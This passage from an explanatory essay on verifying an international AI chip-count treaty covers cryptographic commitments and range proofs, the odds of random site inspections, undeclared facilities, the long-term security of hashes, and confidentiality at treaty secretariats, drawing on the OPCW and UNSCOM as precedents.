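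State A then has to prove that the hidden total T is at most 5 million. One way is to show that 5,000,000 − T is not negative:

1. State B divides g^5,000,000 by the commitment to T. The result is a commitment to the difference, which for State A is 1 million.
2. State A writes the difference with 23 binary digits, enough for any number up to 8,388,607, and commits to each digit.
3. It proves that each committed digit is a 0 or a 1, without showing which.
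4. State B multiplies the digits' commitments together, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and State A proves that the product hides the same number as the commitment from step 1.

A state with 5.3 million chips, 300,000 over the cap, would have to write −300,000 in 23 binary digits. It can't, because the arithmetic wraps around and turns −300,000 into a number too large to fit. Each site's count needs a similar proof, since a state could otherwise lower its total by inventing a site with minus a million chips. State B learns 0.58 bits from these proofs, the same as from a bare statement that State A is under the cap, but the answer now follows from figures State A can no longer change.

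General-purpose proofs can do the same job with an ordinary hash tree. Mohamed and Karame report that the exchange Binance uses this approach, and that a 32-core machine takes about a minute to cover 700 customers. Forty sites would be easy, but at the same rate, all 8.4 million leaves of State A's map would take more than eight days. A treaty should therefore probably use one of the more compact structures that Philippe and colleagues mention, which don't store every empty point.

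*LPOR* (2026), a proposal for simpler proofs by exchanges, objects that such systems are complex and hard for non-specialists to check. This matters for a treaty too, because a minister can understand a report that inspectors counted the chips but would have to rely on a cryptographer to judge a proof.

### Opening entries at random

These proofs would succeed even if State A had committed to false counts, so inspectors have to open entries, visit the sites and count for themselves. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification says inspections could start almost immediately with current technology, but someone has to choose which sites inspectors visit.

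Suppose two of State A's 40 entries are false, and inspectors visit 10 sites chosen at random. They miss both false entries only if both are among the 30 sites they don't visit. The chance is 30 in 40 for one of them, and then 29 in 39 for the other:

chance of missing both = 30/40 × 29/39 = 0.56

If a state reports 40 sites and lies about two of them, inspectors who visit 10 sites at random will find at least one of the two 44 percent of the time. If they visit 20, the chance of missing both falls to 20/40 × 19/39 = 0.24, and they find at least one 76 percent of the time. They would have to visit 31 to reach 95 percent. This assumes that inspectors notice a false report when they visit the site, which they may not if the lie is smaller than the counting error.

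Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that opening a very small part of a committed set can check the rest. This works when the set is large and a high enough proportion of its entries are false. If 1 percent of a million job records were false, opening 300 at random would find at least one false record 95 percent of the time. A set of forty sites is too small for this to work. If only one of the million records were false, opening 300 would probably miss it, and that record might be of a banned run.

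A cheat would put its hidden chips into as few entries as possible. Suppose State A had grown to 5.3 million and committed to 5.0 million. It could hide all 300,000 at one large site, and 20 random visits would find them only half the time. The inspectors would do better to visit all ten sites that hold more than 100,000, which State B can probably see from satellites anyway, and choose 10 of the other 30 at random. If a small site can't take more than 100,000 extra chips without looking like a large one, State A would need at least three false entries among the small sites. The same 20 visits would then find one

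1 − (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) = 72 percent of the time.

Visits also reduce secrecy. If inspectors picked 10 of the 40 sites at random each year, they would see about 27 different sites in four years. If two entries stayed false throughout, inspectors would also have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

State A must not be able to predict which sites will be checked. Mohamed and Karame cite research showing that an exchange could guess which customers would check their balances and falsify the others. They add that a customer might collude, letting the exchange record a balance of zero in return for being paid first. An operator in State A could likewise agree to have its site listed as empty. Mohamed and Karame propose requiring the customer's signature on every change, but signatures from State A's own operators would be weak evidence for State B, because State A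 could order them to sign. A signature from a foreign company that had sold the chips would be better evidence.

Mohamed and Karame also describe exchanges that could borrow assets just before an audit. A chip owner hiding machines would do the reverse and move them out before a visit, so inspectors need to arrive soon after State A learns which sites they have chosen. Philippe and colleagues would have the declaring state promise not to move anything between sites while the list was in effect. Data centres routinely replace failed machines, so a chip treaty would need exceptions for replacements.

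### Sites left off the list

Suppose State A has 4.0 million H100-equivalents at its 40 listed sites and 1.3 million more at a site it left out. Every proof would succeed, and inspectors who visited all 40 would find every entry correct. The commitment binds the state to its entries, but neither the commitment nor the proofs can reveal a site it omitted.

Harack and colleagues explain that undeclared facilities are hard to rule out by any method, because a state can easily show that a facility exists but can hardly prove that no others do. They suggest using the fact that computing power is finite, since the more of the known supply a state can account for, the less it can be hiding. If sales records showed that 5.5 million H100-equivalents had reached State A and it reported 4.0 million, it would have to explain the other 1.5 million. Similarly, MIRI recommends tracking chips instead of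 data centres because so few companies make chips. The rest of the evidence would come from satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

The map tree makes such evidence easier to use. If State B finds a suspicious building, it sends the coordinates and State A opens that leaf. State B can check the answer against the root without relying on a secretariat to look it up in the register. If the site is on the list, both sides can wait for an ordinary inspection. If the leaf is empty, State A has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is there. Philippe and colleagues think this risk of exposure would encourage a state to make a complete list from the start.

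Each challenge also reveals to State A what State B has noticed, and perhaps how State B noticed it. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse challenges to get into places that have nothing to do with the agreement. A treaty would have to limit the number of challenges, or State B could challenge one point on the map after another.

### Secrets that have to last

A chip count soon goes out of date, but the location of a military site may stay sensitive for decades, and State B could keep State A's commitments for that long.

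Hash functions can fail in two ways. If someone can make two files share a hash, State A could change its declaration. If someone can recover a file from its hash, State B could read the declaration. For a 256-bit hash, brute force would take about 2^128 attempts for the first and 2^256 for the second. Philippe and colleagues note that the first kind of failure has been more typical, as with SHA-1, an older function that researchers broke after years of warning. They suggest combining several functions, perhaps one chosen by each state, so that the commitment stays binding if any one of them holds. States could also make new commitments when a function came under suspicion, but this would not protect earlier declarations from the second kind of failure, because State B would still have the old hashes.

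The commitments that add up have the opposite weakness. For any chip count there is some random number that gives the same C, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the count from C alone. But someone who could work out how g and h are related could open C to any count they liked, which would hurt State B. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find that relation, and better mathematics might too.

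Better mathematics became a more pressing worry this month. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues those standards, had said two days earlier that it remained confident in them.

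This gives treaty designers only limited reassurance, because the standards cover encryption and signatures, not treaty commitments. One of them relies entirely on hash functions, which is a good sign for the hash tree, but there is no similar reassurance for commitments of the form g^x × h^r. A new standard also doesn't guarantee lasting security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July one of the company's models helped find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected.

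The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). A treaty can reduce this risk by having State A hand over as little as possible. A single root gives a future codebreaker less to work with than 40 separate commitments, and encrypted copies of the full declaration would give the most.

### Who sees what

A state can give different readers different amounts of detail. Under New START, for example, the two governments exchanged figures for each base but published only a few totals. The table shows how State A might divide its information.

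| Reader | What State A gives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public | "At or below 5 million" | The answer changes when State A crosses the cap |
| Other parties | The band from 2.5 to 5 million, the root and the proof about the total | Someone breaks the commitments years later |
| Secretariat | The exact total | Staff pass it on |
| Inspectors, on a random visit or a challenge | One site's entry, and access to the site | Inspectors notice things unrelated to the treaty |

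Inspectors may be the easiest of these to accept. Harack and colleagues argue that a person walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, machines and cables they came to check. They advise states to keep AI hardware away from military equipment so that inspectors don't see that equipment. For armed forces that can't reveal where their chips are, they raise the idea of a data centre in a shipping container. Both sides would check the hardware and seal it in with sensors, and the owner would then drive the container to a secret place. They call this highly speculative. A rival could, for instance, set off small earth tremors and locate the container from the times its sensors detected them.

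The secretariat is the hardest to get right, and the OPCW, which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, has detailed rules for its own. Under the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (published by the OPCW and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the secretariat may ask states for only the minimum information it needs. Its staff may share confidential data only with colleagues who need it, and its director-general reports every year on how the rules are working. States classify what they submit, and the level of protection depends on that classification (OPCW 2008). During an inspection, the annex lets a state point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The OPCW Preparatory Commission also planned procedures for breaches and a commission to settle confidentiality disputes.

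These rules depend on people keeping secrets. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave (OPCW 2015). That would be long enough for a chip count, but not for the location of a military site. The IMF lets only four staff see each country's currency reserves. If each of four people had a 2 percent chance a year of passing on State A's total, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 1 − 0.98^40, or 55 percent.

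The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s shows what can go wrong when inspectors have another employer. It drew its 900 inspectors from more than 35 countries, and the UN refused to disclose their backgrounds, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. In January 1999 the Washington Post reported that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence he found convincing that inspectors had helped American eavesdropping (quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy). The commission's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied. A month later a former inspector, Scott Ritter, alleged that the CIA had worked closely with the commission as early as 1992, according to the Arms Control Association. The full extent of the commission's work with American intelligence is still unclear, but the suspicion was enough to damage the inspections.

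The obvious source of skilled staff is the governments that already employ them. In a letter released by the US Department of Defense, an American official offered the commission's successor more personnel under an arrangement that already let active-duty soldiers work in the UN Secretariat. A compute treaty would also need staff supplied by governments, because the people who understand large AI clusters mostly work in the United States and China.

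If State B's officials work in the secretariat and can read State A's file, submitting a figure to the secretariat is the same as sending it to State B. Under the evenly spread prior used earlier, an exact total would then give State B 6.7 bits, compared with 1.58 bits from the published band. The same is true if staff are independent but the treaty lets State B demand the files, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. Such a secretariat could still keep State A's figures from the public and from smaller countries. Hiring only citizens of neutral countries would help, as long as neither rival could recruit or pressure them.

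Commitments reduce the problem because State A keeps its own figures. A secretariat that holds only the root and the entries it has opened can't leak the rest. But it can't compare State A's exact total with State B's records of chip sales, and such comparisons are one of the main reasons to have a secretariat.

A jointly built machine might do that comparison instead. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. State A would load its figures, the machine would check them against the commitments, and agreed code would run the test and release only the result. State B could also load its sales records without revealing them. Harack points out that both sides can inspect the code line by line, and that it can be designed to erase the figures afterwards, whereas an inspector would remember them. The treaty would have to allow only one comparison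 per period, or State B could narrow down the total by repeatedly entering invented sales figures.

Checking what the chips did would demand far more of such a machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes rerunning a state's declared work in a trusted data centre, which would need details that might be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Parts of the technology exist. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have run jointly inspected code on private data from several organisations. But commercial versions were not built to resist a major power, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on them against a determined United States or China. Until something stronger exists, State A would be wise to load only figures whose exposure it could tolerate.
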